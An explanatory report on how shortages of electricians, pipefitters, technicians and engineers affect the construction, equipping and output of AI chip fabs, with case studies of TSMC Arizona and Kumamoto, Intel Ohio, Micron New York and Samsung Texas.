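# Skilled labour as a limit on the growth of AI compute

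## How AI chips are made, who does the work, and when labour is the limit

AI compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips that do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A handful of companies make the parts of an accelerator in fabs, factories that build chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A fab takes thousands of people to build and thousands more to run, and many of them need skills that take a long time to learn.

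Governments have begun to make policy on the supply of these workers. According to *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026), the US share of the world's wafer fabrication fell from around 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2023, and Congress set aside $52.7 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to win some of it back. Companies building fabs in the US soon complained that they could not find workers. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the largest maker of advanced chips, delayed the opening of its first Arizona fab from late 2024 to 2025 because it lacked specialised labour, Manufacturing Dive reported. It is harder to tell whether such shortages reduce the amount of AI compute in the world, because a plant can be short of staff while something else limits its output.

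### From wafer to data centre

An accelerator combines two products made in different factories. One is the processor, or logic die, which does the calculating. *AI Chip Components*, by Epoch AI, uses an estimate that TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic wafers. The leading AI processors come from TSMC's "3-nanometre" and "5-nanometre" lines (the names mark generations of the manufacturing process). Each wafer provides dozens of usable dies. Testing the wafer and cutting it up takes one to four weeks. Typically 50% to 85% of the dies work, and this share, called the yield, falls as dies get larger.

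The other product is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in their own fabs. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of HBM, and its later B300 has 288.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. In TSMC's main version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor dies and memory stacks sit on a shared base, connected by very fine wiring. Epoch AI allows about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing. A failure at this stage is expensive because the plant has to scrap a good processor and good memory along with the faulty package. The finished accelerator goes into a server, but it cannot run until a data centre has the power, cooling and network links for it. Until then, it does not add to compute supply, which is the AI computing capacity that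 companies produce and put into service in a given period.

A short formula connects wafers to accelerators:

wafers = accelerators ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

If an accelerator uses one processor die, a wafer holds 60 dies and packaging yield is 95%, each wafer produces about 34 accelerators at a die yield of 60% and about 43 at 75%. Engineers who achieve that improvement raise output by a quarter without any new construction. This is one reason why the number of workers in a group is a poor guide to how much they contribute.

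### The four stages of a fab's life

Construction comes first. Electricians, pipefitters, welders and other building tradespeople put up the shell, then install the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, which SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, treats as a separate phase. The central space is the cleanroom, the dust-controlled hall where wafers are processed. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* gives a figure of 6,000 construction workers for a typical fab, and SEMI puts a large project at around 10,000 a day. The fab builder Exyte estimates 30 to 40 million hours of work, according to Semiconductor Digest, which is 15,000 to 20,000 person-years at 2,000 hours a year.

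How long a fab takes to build depends heavily on the country. Exyte gives the example of a very large fab in Taiwan that went up in about 20 months. Intel says a typical fab takes three to five years. According to the CHIPS Program Office's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024), TSMC began its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and in 2024 expected volume production by the first half of 2025, about four years after it began. (The office is part of the US Commerce Department and distributes CHIPS Act money.) The comparison is rough, since volume production comes well after the building is up. But TSMC was copying an existing fab in Tainan as closely as the site allowed, so a novel design explains little of the gap. Labour might explain some of it, as might the more than 600 permits that the Arizona site required.

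In the second stage, tool installation, workers move the production machines, or tools, into the cleanroom, connect them and qualify them for use. Intel counts 1,200 production tools in a typical fab. Exyte's larger example had 2,000, with about 50 pipe and utility connections each, or roughly 100,000 in all. Pipefitters and electricians make the connections, and technicians and engineers, many from the companies that built the tools, get them working to specification.

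Micron, an American memory maker, plans four fabs at Clay, New York. The CHIPS Program Office's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025) gives the original schedule. The first fab was to be ready for equipment in the second quarter of 2028 and to start operating about nine months later, in the first quarter of 2029. Micron has since pushed the dates back, but the intervals still show how much the stages overlap. In the fourth fab, for example, installation was to continue into the year after opening.

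The next stage is the ramp, when a new fab goes from first wafers to full output. Process engineers do most of the work at this stage, setting up and adjusting the manufacturing steps and finding the causes of defects. Micron's plan had the fourth fab opening in 2041 and the site reaching full production in 2045. Skilled labour explains only part of that four-year gap, because a company also adds machines gradually.

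After that the fab runs day and night for as long as its products sell. Each Micron fab needs at least 2,000 manufacturing employees, most of them on four overlapping shifts of 11.5 hours. Construction needs about 4,200 workers at its peak, but the peak lasts only about six months for each fab. A shortage of builders is therefore temporary, though it recurs with every new project and is larger than a shortage of operating staff, which lasts as long as the fab does.

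### Three groups of workers

The phrase "skilled labour shortage" combines building tradespeople, technicians and engineers, even though they train differently and belong to labour markets of very different sizes.

Electricians and pipefitters mostly learn through apprenticeships that combine paid work with classes. Fabs have further requirements, such as specialty welding and cleanroom experience. These workers will travel to a large project, though most projects draw first on people nearby. For its first New York fab, Micron hoped to find 76% of the construction labour within 90 miles, while the CHIPS Program Office assumed a more cautious 64%. A peak workforce of 4,200 equals about 30% of all construction employment in the region in 2022. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* points out that electricians can work on many kinds of building, so fabs have to compete for them with other builders,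 including housebuilders.

Technicians, who usually don't have a four-year degree, maintain, calibrate and repair the machines. Karsten and Koslosky find that firms recruit them almost exclusively from the area around the fab, so a surplus in one city does little to relieve a shortage in another. A course that Intel and TSMC developed with community colleges in Arizona teaches cleanroom rules, safety and basic tools in 40 hours over ten days. Intel's apprenticeship for facilities technicians takes a year, and an associate's degree normally takes two. After any of these, technicians still need time on the job before they can diagnose an unfamiliar fault in a complex machine.

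Engineers and scientists make up 39% of the American fabrication workforce. They need at least a bachelor's degree and often a master's or a doctorate. In a 2023 survey by the US Commerce Department, firms reported that engineers new to the industry needed another one to two years of specialised training. The job market for engineers and scientists is national, and for the most highly qualified it is international. Foreign students earned six in ten of the advanced degrees that American universities awarded in the relevant fields in 2024. At a roundtable held in May 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, participants worried more about the supply of people with advanced degrees than about the supply of technicians. They reasoned that a company can pay a local college to train more technicians, but a doctorate takes years and immigration rules limit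 the hiring of foreign workers.

This makes any single shortage figure hard to use. A thousand extra electricians in Phoenix could help finish a cleanroom months earlier, but they would not raise the yield of a nearby fab.

### What it means for labour to bind

SEMI calls skilled labour the biggest constraint on the semiconductor boom, ahead of capital and technology. Forecasting compute requires the economic meaning of "constraint", which is narrower than the everyday meaning of anything that makes life difficult.

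Suppose a plant uses three inputs in fixed proportions. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the amounts available, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the amount of each that one accelerator needs. Output is then

Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, x₃/a₃)

An input is a binding constraint if having more of it would raise output now, with all other inputs unchanged. Under this formula, only an input with the strictly smallest ratio is binding. If two inputs tie for the smallest ratio, neither is binding on its own, because output rises only if the plant gets more of both.

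Here is an invented packaging plant in a given month:

| Input | Available | Needed per accelerator | Output it would allow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HBM stacks | 800,000 | 8 | 100,000 |
| Slots on the packaging line | 130,000 | 1 | 130,000 |
| Technicians | 600 | 1/200 of a month's work | 120,000 |

The plant makes 100,000 accelerators, and the supply of HBM limits its output. Its managers want 650 technicians, enough to run the line at its full capacity of 130,000, but they cannot fill the last 50 posts even after raising pay by a fifth. They could reasonably call this a labour shortage, but hiring 50 more technicians would not raise output, because there would be no memory for them to package. An extra 8,000 HBM stacks would let the existing staff make 1,000 more accelerators.

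Labour becomes the limit once the plant has more than 960,000 memory stacks a month, enough for 120,000 accelerators. Beyond that point, if memory supply keeps up, each additional technician lets the plant make 200 more accelerators a month until the line reaches capacity. The plant has reason to pay more today both because labour may become the limit and because a rival might hire its staff away.

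In the real industry too, the input that companies spend more on is not necessarily the one that limits production. Epoch AI estimates that the big American accelerator designers spent three times as much on HBM as on CoWoS packaging in 2024, but that packaging was the input they had almost used up by the end of that year.

The formula treats workers like parts, so it overstates how much labour limits production, because a shortage of workers is usually easier to work around than a shortage of parts. An accelerator designed for eight memory stacks needs all eight, but managers who are short of workers can pay overtime, bring in contractors, automate a task or fly in experienced staff from another site.

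A shortage of electricians today can reduce the number of cleanrooms ready in 2029, but not this year's chip output, which depends on fabs that builders started several years ago. The test works for each stage separately if it is applied to that stage's own product (finished cleanrooms, qualified tools, or working chips).

### From a vacancy to a cap on output

People who write about shortages often confuse five different things. A vacancy is an unfilled post. In 2022 about 5% of engineering posts in American chip manufacturing were vacant, according to Karsten and Koslosky, but every industry has some vacancies because people change jobs and replacing them takes time. A shortage at the current wage exists when employers want more workers at that wage than are willing to take the work. Higher pay may end it by drawing people from other jobs or regions, leaving employers with higher costs.

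That cost can be bearable for a fab. If every one of Exyte's 30 to 40 million hours cost $20 more, the bill would rise by $600 million to $800 million. Exyte puts the cost of the building, without the machines, at $4 billion to $6 billion. An increase of 10% to 20% on the building might send a marginal project to another country, but a company whose products have sold out would probably pay it.

When a labour shortage delays chips, the compute they would have supplied in the meantime is lost. Labour caps output when no realistic pay offer would raise it within the period in question, so whether there is a cap depends on the length of that period. New process engineers need a year or two of training beyond their degrees, so their number may be close to fixed for next year's increase in production but quite flexible over ten years.

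Three signs would suggest that labour is the limit. The first is that wages for fab technicians or pipefitters rise faster than wages for comparable work in the same region. This is the weakest sign, because the invented plant above also raised pay. Idle finished cleanrooms are better evidence if the machines are there and customers want the chips, since weak demand also leaves cleanrooms empty. The most direct sign is a project that falls behind schedule because it lacks workers, even though the equipment is ready to install.

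Micron's New York project shows how hard it can be to tell what caused a delay. Construction of the first fab was to run from late 2025 to the second quarter of 2028. Under the revised plan of November 2025, it is due to run from the second quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2030 (Central New York Business Journal), which moves the start by two quarters and the finish by nine. In a statement published by WRVO (2025), a local radio station, Micron attributed the change to how long new fabs have taken to build elsewhere in the United States and did not mention labour. But the county executive blamed "longer construction cycles and labour shortages", according to Construction Kenya.

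Both may be right, since a lack of electricians is one reason American fabs are slow to build. But Micron changed its schedule before main construction began, so the new dates reflect its expectations and cannot show that anyone had run short of workers at Clay. The better test will come in 2027, when the project is expected to reach 3,000 construction workers, according to SMACNA, an association of sheet-metal contractors (*Micron Project Expected to Reach 3,000 Construction Workers*, 2026).

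## Building the plant: electricians, pipefitters and construction delays

The trades that are hardest to find do most of their work in the second half of a fab's construction. SEMI's claim that skilled labour limits the semiconductor boom more than capital or technology comes from an article by Joycelyn Yue, who manages subcontractor relations at the construction company Skanska. Skanska has first-hand experience of the shortage, but Yue gives no figures to support the claim.

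The shell is fairly ordinary heavy construction. At Intel's site in New Albany, Ohio, crews spent the first three years laying underground pipes, building trenches for utilities and pouring more than 200,000 cubic yards of concrete, according to Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025). Concrete crews and ironworkers who have worked on bridges, warehouses or power stations can do this work.

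Fit-out turns the shell into a working plant. Electricians build the substations and run the cables, sheet-metal workers hang the air ducts, and pipefitters install the water, gas and drainage lines. A leading-edge fab can use around five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Yue puts mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems at roughly 25% of a fab's construction cost, or $1 billion to $1.5 billion if the building costs $4 billion to $6 billion, as Exyte estimates.

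The most demanding part is the high-purity piping, which carries ultrapure water, gases and chemicals to the machines. A speck of metal or a trace of moisture in a line can ruin wafers, and some of the gases are poisonous or catch fire in air. Pipefitters join polished stainless-steel tubes with an orbital welder, a clamp that carries an electric arc around the joint. During welding, argon flows through the tubes to keep oxygen away from the hot metal. The crew then tests each line for leaks, particles and moisture.

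A pipefitter from an oil refinery has most of the skills needed to build a cleanroom but isn't used to working in one. Once the cleanroom's filters are running, everyone inside wears a suit, wipes down their tools and does any cutting elsewhere. These rules slow the work, especially when people are still learning them. A mistake may go unnoticed until the first wafers come out with defects. So a contractor who is short of 200 cleanroom electricians can't fill the gap just by hiring 200 electricians without cleanroom experience.

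Yue reports shortages, especially in electrical and mechanical work, and finds that skill levels vary by region even among established contractors and unions. Experienced workers are retiring while the next generation is only starting, leaving few mid-career workers. Contractors can partly work around these shortages by prefabricating sections of pipework in a workshop, where fewer people can do more, or by splitting one large electrical contract into smaller packages so that new firms work beside experienced ones.

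### How long a fab takes in different countries

VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days, with large differences between regions:

| Region | Average days, 1990–2020 |
|---|---:|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
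| Americas (mostly the US) | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The average time to build a new fab in the US rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Taiwan's average rose from 610 days in the 1990s to 703 in the 2000s, then fell to 642 in the 2010s, about nine months less than the American average. China's fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

Practice may explain some of this. The US built 55 fabs on new sites in the 1990s and only 22 in the 2010s, while China's count rose from 14 to 95. McKinsey found that few American builders had the experience for the job, because the country had gone more than 20 years without large-scale fab construction. The 22 fabs built in the 2010s were smaller, and no American project in the thirty years VerWey studied could start 100,000 wafers a month. But Taiwan built about the same number of fabs in each decade and its construction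 times still rose and fell, and fabs became more complex everywhere, so we can't tell from the counts alone how much practice matters.

More recent figures from Exyte, reported by Semiconductor Digest, show a wider gap: 38 months in the US and 34 in Europe, compared with about 20 for a very large fab in Taiwan. But Exyte counts from permitting and design, while VerWey counts only from the start of construction.

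### Separating labour from permits and working hours

VerWey blames permits for part of the American delay, but his measure leaves out the permits a company needs before it can build, so most of the nine-month gap must have arisen after work began. Exyte's gap, which includes permits and design, is about 18 months. The comparison is rough because the two sources cover different fabs in different years, but it suggests that around half of the American delay comes before construction starts, and more electricians would not shorten that half. *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a presidential council's finding that permits for larger American fabs can take 12 to 18 months.

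For the time on site, simple arithmetic links the size of the crew to the length of the job:

N = H ÷ (h × T)

The average number of workers needed to build a fab is the total hours of work divided by the hours each person works over the construction period. If a fab takes 35 million hours, the middle of Exyte's range, and each person works 2,000 hours a year, finishing in 30 months requires 7,000 workers on average, and finishing in 20 months requires 10,500. Fast construction therefore needs large crews, which is why a big site can have 10,000 people on it in a day. Overtime is the main alternative to a larger crew. If everyone worked 3,000 hours a year, or about 60 hours a week, 7,000 people could finish in 20 months, although tired people work more slowly and make more mistakes.

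Other proposed causes of slow American construction affect different parts of this calculation. Stricter building codes raise H because there is more to install and inspect. Inexperience raises H because crews have to redo some of the work. A thin supplier network also raises it, since a crew waiting for a valve is still paid. A shortage of workers limits N, and a larger supply of qualified workers would remove only that part of the delay.

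Exyte attributes the slow American pace to the time it takes to get permits and to builders not working around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The lack of night work is partly a labour problem. Night shifts let more people use the same crowded building, but the contractor has to find those people, and one that can't fill the day shift gains little from being allowed to work at night.

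### Intel in Ohio

Intel announced its New Albany project in January 2022 and planned to start making chips there by late 2025. It later moved the date to 2027, according to ENR's *Intel Delays Completion of First Ohio Plant to 2030*. In February 2025 Intel delayed the project again, and it now plans to finish the first fab in 2030 and start operating it in 2030 or 2031, with the second to follow in 2032.

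Karsten and Koslosky use Ohio as an example of delay caused by a lack of electricians and pipefitters, citing a trade-press article from February 2024. Naga Chandrasekaran, Intel's head of manufacturing, gave staff a different reason in the letter announcing the 2025 change. He wrote that the company wanted to match the start of production to demand and to spend its capital responsibly. Intel would build more slowly, but would speed up if customers wanted the capacity. He did not mention a shortage of labour. Workers may have been scarce in 2024, but that doesn't explain why Intel chose to slow construction a year later.

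The hours worked fit Intel's account. Crews had worked 6.4 million hours by January 2025 and about 10 million roughly a year later, according to Axios' *As stock soars, good vibes are back for Intel in Ohio* (2026). The extra 3.6 million hours equal a year of full-time work for about 1,800 people, while the project was supposed to create 7,000 construction jobs, according to Axios' *Intel's Ohio One project delayed until at least 2030* (2025). A labour shortage could also keep a crew that small. But in August 2026 a county commissioner told the public radio station WYSU that, as far as he knew, Intel had not yet ordered its production machines, which take about two years to arrive (*Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab*, 2026). If he is right, more electricians in 2025 would have finished the cleanroom sooner, but there would have been no machines to put in it.

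Labour may matter more from now on. Hess's *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (2026) reports that AI has raised demand for chips and that Intel is paying bonuses for overtime to get its Ohio site finished by 2031. In October 2026 crews were still putting up structural steel, according to EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026), so most of the difficult work and the big demand for pipefitters and cleanroom electricians are still to come.

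### Micron in New York

Micron's first New York fab, at Clay, was originally due for completion in 2028, but by July 2026 that date had slipped to 2030. Weak demand does not explain the delay. That month, Micron raised its planned American investment to more than $250 billion through 2035 because AI had increased demand for memory, according to *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026).

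Micron attributed the delay to the slow pace of building new fabs in the US, and the county executive, Ryan McMahon, also cited a shortage of labour. He told reporters that the expertise to build fabs was new to the US, according to the Central New York Business Journal. The director of the county's industrial development agency instead called the delay "a coordination issue", WRVO reported. McMahon thought the 2030 date might be a worst case and still expected the fab to be built in 2029.

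Permitting delayed the project before a labour shortage could. Micron announced it in 2022, and the CHIPS Program Office did not complete its environmental decision until 16 December 2025, according to NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*. Congress has exempted some other CHIPS projects from this review. Micron also had a quicker alternative in Idaho, where it brought forward its second fab during 2025 and moved some of its federal subsidy, as Tom's Hardware (2025) reported.

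Park Ji-eun (2026), writing for the South Korean site iNews24, reported that crews poured the first concrete in Clay on 9 July 2026 and that production was expected to start in 2029. *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026), published in December by the local site Fingerlakes1, gives 2030. At the average American pace of the 2010s, a fab begun in July 2026 would start production in January 2029. The 2030 date is about a year later than that, but the Clay fab is much larger than those used to calculate the average. Some of the extra year may well allow for scarce labour, but Micron has not published a breakdown.

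### Samsung in Texas

Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and aimed to have it running in the second half of 2024. The market research firm TrendForce later reported a delay to 2025 and attributed it to federal subsidies that Samsung had not received. Samsung missed that date too. It also lacked a large customer for the plant until July 2025, when it won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla, which Elon Musk said would be made at Taylor. The missing subsidies and the lack of a large customer explain this delay better than a shortage of pipefitters does, because a company without a large customer has little reason to hurry construction.

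Of these projects, only Micron's has a delay that anyone close to it has blamed on labour, and that person is a county official. TSMC blamed a lack of skilled workers for its late start in Arizona, but the problem arose largely during equipment installation.

Measuring the labour shortage by counting late American fabs therefore overestimates it. But weak demand can also hide a shortage, because a company that builds slowly never finds out how many workers it could have hired. Intel's slow years are little evidence of whether Ohio could have supplied 7,000 construction workers at once. With AI demand so strong, several companies may soon try to hire on that scale at the same time.

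### Competition from data centres

Data centres need many of the same workers as chip plants. According to Yue, the two kinds of project have concentrated construction in a few places, where companies compete for the same electricians. One of these places is New Albany, where Amazon, Google and Meta all have data centres. Yue gives no figures for the effect on pay or schedules. The overlap is only partial, because data centres need a great deal of electrical work and a good deal of pipework for cooling, but no welders experienced with toxic gas lines. Competition should therefore be strongest for electricians and weaker for high-purity pipefitters.

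Data-centre owners can often bid more for electricians, because a late building can leave expensive chips idle. Suppose a building will hold 50,000 accelerators that cost $40,000 each, or $2 billion in total, and that they lose a fifth of their purchase price every year. If the chips are ready and the building isn't, a six-month delay costs $200 million. If 1,000 extra electricians working 1,000 hours each would prevent that delay, the owner could pay them $200 an hour above the normal rate and break even. These numbers are invented, but they show why a cloud company might willingly pay wages that would seem absurd to a housebuilder. Fab owners have a similar incentive, since chipmaking machines cost even more, but those machines haven't arrived during most of the fit-out, so a delay leaves less capital idle.

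An electrician who moves from a fab to a data centre changes when compute arrives as well as how much of it there is. At any moment,

compute in service = min(accelerators delivered, accelerators that powered buildings can hold)

Moving electricians and pipefitters from fab construction to data centre construction delays the fab, which takes away some compute several years later. The move adds compute within months if finished accelerators are idle for lack of power, but adds nothing in the near term if completed data centres are already short of chips.

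The size of the loss also differs. A six-month delay to a data centre for 50,000 accelerators keeps those chips idle for half a year, and then the owner catches up. A six-month delay to a fab that supplies 500,000 accelerators a year leaves the world 250,000 short until someone builds extra capacity. However, the missing chips don't reduce the compute available if no data centre would have been ready to run them, so a forecaster who adds the losses from late fabs to those from late data centres will count some of them twice.

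### When the crews leave

Karsten and Koslosky warn that the present wave of construction is large but temporary. They argue that the specialised workforce companies are now assembling may disperse when the first fabs are finished, unless a predictable series of projects follows. The next expansion or modernisation would then face the same shortage and high costs. Electricians who leave for data centres or hospitals keep their trade but get out of practice at cleanroom work, and teams that had learned to work together break up.

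Dorsey Hager, who leads the building trades council in Columbus, has the same worry about New Albany. Hager said on America's Work Force Union Podcast in November 2026 that keeping workers matters more than recruiting them, and he hopes that Intel and its contractor Bechtel will go straight from the first two fabs to a third and fourth. Continuous work would benefit the union members he represents, but Micron's schedule suggests that it would benefit the owner too. The first fab at Clay is scheduled to take more than four years, and the second is scheduled to take three, from the end of 2030 to the end of 2033. Some of the time saved comes from building roads and utilities only once, and some of the rest should come from having an experienced crew follow a nearly identical design.

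Even this schedule won't keep everyone employed, because the trades work in sequence. Micron plans to start building the second fab just as the first one finishes, which suits the foundation crews. But the pipefitters and electricians who complete the first fab in 2030 will have no shell to work in yet. At the first fab, McMahon expected foundations in 2026 and a weathertight building during 2027. If the second fab follows a similar timetable, the most specialised workers would wait about a year, long enough for most of them to take another job. Micron could close the gap by starting the second fab earlier, but then it would need more concrete crews while the first fab was still at its busiest.

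Crews can also move between companies. Bechtel is the general contractor in Ohio. It will also build the first phase at Clay, according to *50.000 Jobs* (2026), a report on the German site FinanzNachrichten. Under the original dates, Intel's first fab would have opened in 2025 and Micron's would have needed fit-out crews a year or two later, so experienced workers could have moved from one to the other. Both companies now plan to finish a fab in 2030, so they will be looking for high-purity welders at the same time, partly because a lack of customers delayed Intel's project.

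## Installing the equipment: TSMC in Arizona and Japan

In July 2023, TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab after the building was already standing. TSMC said this was because it could not find enough people to install the machines. Arizona is the best-documented case of a labour shortage delaying an advanced fab. A fab that TSMC was building in Japan at the same time opened on schedule.

### From the loading dock to production

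Tool installation begins before the machines arrive. Crews first run pipes and cables to the points under the cleanroom floor where each machine will connect, a step the American builder JE Dunn calls "prefac". When a machine arrives, workers uncrate it, clean it, move it into the cleanroom and set it level in its exact position.

Hook-up comes next. In *Tool Install Meeting demands of complex semiconductor projects*, Mark Mak, whose team at Exyte does this work, lists the connections: power, cooling water, process gases, chemicals, exhaust and data. Many machines also need drains and vacuum from pumps on the floor below. The pipefitters and electricians work among expensive machines, so a careless cut or a leaking joint can do a lot of damage.

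Field engineers from the machine's supplier then start it up, align and calibrate it, and show the buyer that it meets its specification. In one job advertisement on Hirebase, the supplier leads this stage and the fab's own technicians assist.

The last step is qualification, in which the fab's process engineers run test wafers through the machine and measure the results, such as film thickness or the number of stray particles. In Arizona, the machines had to give the same results as those in the Tainan fab that TSMC was copying. A machine can pass its maker's tests but fail qualification, in which case the engineers have to adjust it and try again.

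A fab can't start production with only most of its equipment, because each wafer passes through many types of machine and a single missing type stops the line. If crews work at a steady pace, the time needed is roughly

installation time = machines × crew-weeks per machine ÷ number of crews

If each of the 1,200 machines in Intel's figure kept an experienced crew busy for three weeks, 70 crews would finish in about a year and 35 crews in about two. The crew numbers are invented, but they show how a shortage of specialists can delay an entire fab. New crews help less than this calculation implies, because experienced people have to stop their own work to train them.

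Tool installation takes few specialists compared with the workforce that builds a fab. Arcadis' *Supporting Tool Installation for a semi-conductor leader* reports more than 850,000 hours of work on one American installation project. That is about 425 person-years, or 2% to 3% of Exyte's estimate for building a fab. A shortage of a few hundred installers can therefore hold up a project that employs many thousands of builders.

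### Why experienced installers are scarce

Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, was not surprised by the Arizona delay. He told Bloomberg that the skills for building fabs had developed over decades in only a few places, mainly Taiwan and South Korea and to some extent China, according to Ars Technica's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient*.

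People learn to install chipmaking machines by installing them, and much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. They can practise only where companies keep building fabs, as they have in Taiwan. Companies built so few fabs in the US in the 2010s that an American electrician could easily have worked the whole decade without connecting a chipmaking machine.

TSMC's way of working adds to the concentration. More than 90% of its capacity and 87% of its employees are in Taiwan (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025, *TSMC Overseas Fabs*). Many companies hire one firm to deliver a complete plant, but TSMC awards separate contracts for each part of the job and directs the contractors itself. This saves time when the contractors have worked for TSMC for a decade and know what it wants, but a new contractor has to learn TSMC's methods on the job. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan are also all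 within three hours' drive of each other, so an installer who has trouble with a machine can get help the same day from someone who has installed the same model at another fab.

### The first Arizona fab

TSMC announced the Arizona project in 2020 and began construction in April 2021. Austin Commercial of Dallas and CTCI Americas of Houston led the work, according to ENR's *Taiwan Semiconductor Plans to Build Second Fab at Phoenix Site*, and TSMC also brought in contractors from Taiwan. Crews finished the building around mid-2022, slightly late, and started installing machines that December, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Postpones Mass Production at Arizona Fab to 2025*. Equipping a cleanroom normally takes about a year.

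On 20 July 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that production at the Arizona fab would slip to 2025. He said the fab was entering a critical phase of installing its most advanced equipment, and too few workers had the expertise to do it (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023). He said TSMC would temporarily send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers.

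*TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) cites a June report by Nikkei Asia that TSMC was seeking American visas for about 500 people. A dispute with the unions followed. TSMC did not give a total. The group was to include specialists in a fab's mechanical and electrical systems as well as in its machines, so the shortage seems to have affected the last part of construction too. Five hundred people are only about 4% of the 12,000 who were then on site every day, but at 2,000 hours each they can do a million hours of work in a year, more than the entire Arcadis project took.

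Production began sooner than Liu had expected. According to TSMC's annual report for 2024, the fab entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of that year, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan.

The industry's best-known labour delay, at TSMC's Arizona fab, may have lasted anywhere from zero to 14 months, depending on the baseline. Gordon gives late 2024 as the original target, which would mean the fab opened on time. Tom's Hardware gives early 2024, which would make it about nine months late. TSMC told Ars Technica that an advanced fab of similar scale typically takes two and a half to three years to build. Arizona took 42 to 44 months, which is 6 to 14 months longer.

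### The first Kumamoto fab

TSMC began building in Kumamoto, on the southern Japanese island of Kyushu, in April 2022, a year after it began in Arizona. The fab belongs to a subsidiary in which Sony, Toyota and the car-parts maker Denso hold minority stakes, according to TSMC (2024).

Kajima, the Japanese general contractor, had to find 7,000 workers quickly. According to Taipei Times (2024), recruiters brought people from all over Japan and offered them housing. One recruiter recalled that a job that normally paid ¥30,000 paid ¥50,000 at the TSMC site, two-thirds more. Construction continued day and night, and residents called the site the "nightless castle". By 2023 the shortage had become a surplus, and one worker described arriving to find he had nothing to do.

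Kajima finished the outer walls of TSMC's Kumamoto plant by December 2023, and engineers worked four shifts a day to set up the production lines. Trial production lasted until November 2024, and mass production began in December as planned, according to The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Begins Semiconductor Mass Production at Kumamoto Plant in Japan*.

| | Arizona, first fab | Kumamoto, first fab |
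|---|---|---|
| Construction began | April 2021 | April 2022 |
| Machine installation began | December 2022 | About December 2023 |
| Mass production began | October–December 2024 | December 2024 |
| Construction start to installation | 20 months | About 20 months |
| Installation to production | 22–24 months | About 12 months |
| Process generation | 4 nm | 12–28 nm |
| Workers on site | 12,000 a day | 7,000 recruited |

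### What the comparison can tell us

Both sites took 20 months to reach the installation stage, and Arizona lost its 10 to 12 months afterwards. That fits Liu's explanation very well, but it depends on when installation began in earnest in Arizona. The December 2022 date comes from a ceremony that President Biden attended, and a company can install its first machine for a ceremony long before the rest of the cleanroom is ready. In July 2023 Liu said the critical phase was just beginning. If serious installation began only then, Arizona lost about seven of those months before it and three to five during it.

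Japan also lacked a ready supply of people who knew TSMC's methods. Staff from Taiwan led the installation in Kumamoto as well, and some Japanese workers, frustrated by the strict instructions and complicated procedures, quit despite the high pay. The difference from Arizona was that TSMC could easily put its own people in charge. Kumamoto is a two-hour flight from Taiwan, and TSMC expected more than 300 of the fab's 1,700 staff to come from Taiwan, according to Taiwan News. Sony also helped find engineers. In Arizona, TSMC was still negotiating for visas after installation had fallen behind.

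So the comparison is more about how quickly TSMC could combine its own specialists with a large local workforce willing to work nights than about the skills of Japanese and American workers. TSMC calls its projects in different countries "inherently incomparable", and several other differences could have produced the same gap.

The most obvious difference is the manufacturing process. Kumamoto makes camera-sensor and car chips with older processes, which need fewer steps and no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, the most complex in a modern fab. The two-fab plans for each site give a rough idea of the difference. Arizona was to cost $40 billion for 600,000 wafers a year, or about $67,000 for each wafer of annual capacity. Kumamoto was to cost more than $20 billion for about 1.2 million wafers a year, or about $17,000 each. High American building costs explain part of this gap, but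 an advanced line also needs more machines, and more expensive ones, for each wafer of capacity.

Kumamoto's older process may have helped it keep to its schedule, but the difference in process can't explain why Arizona took longer than TSMC's norm of two and a half to three years, because that norm is for advanced fabs. Arizona's overrun has to come from something about building in the US, or from weak demand.

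Permits are a plausible cause of the delay in Arizona. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in January 2025 that every step there required a permit and that the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, according to Reuters' *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan* (2025). Local authorities had no rules for many parts of a chip plant, so TSMC spent $35 million on experts who helped to establish 18,000 of them. Wei also mentioned a shortage of skilled workers as one of several causes. The whole project took 42 to 44 months, only 1.2 to 1.5 times TSMC's norm, so "twice as long" can't refer to all of it, but it may describe individual steps. If those steps included connecting gases and chemicals, permits would have slowed installation too, and labour would not be the only possible cause of a delay at that stage.

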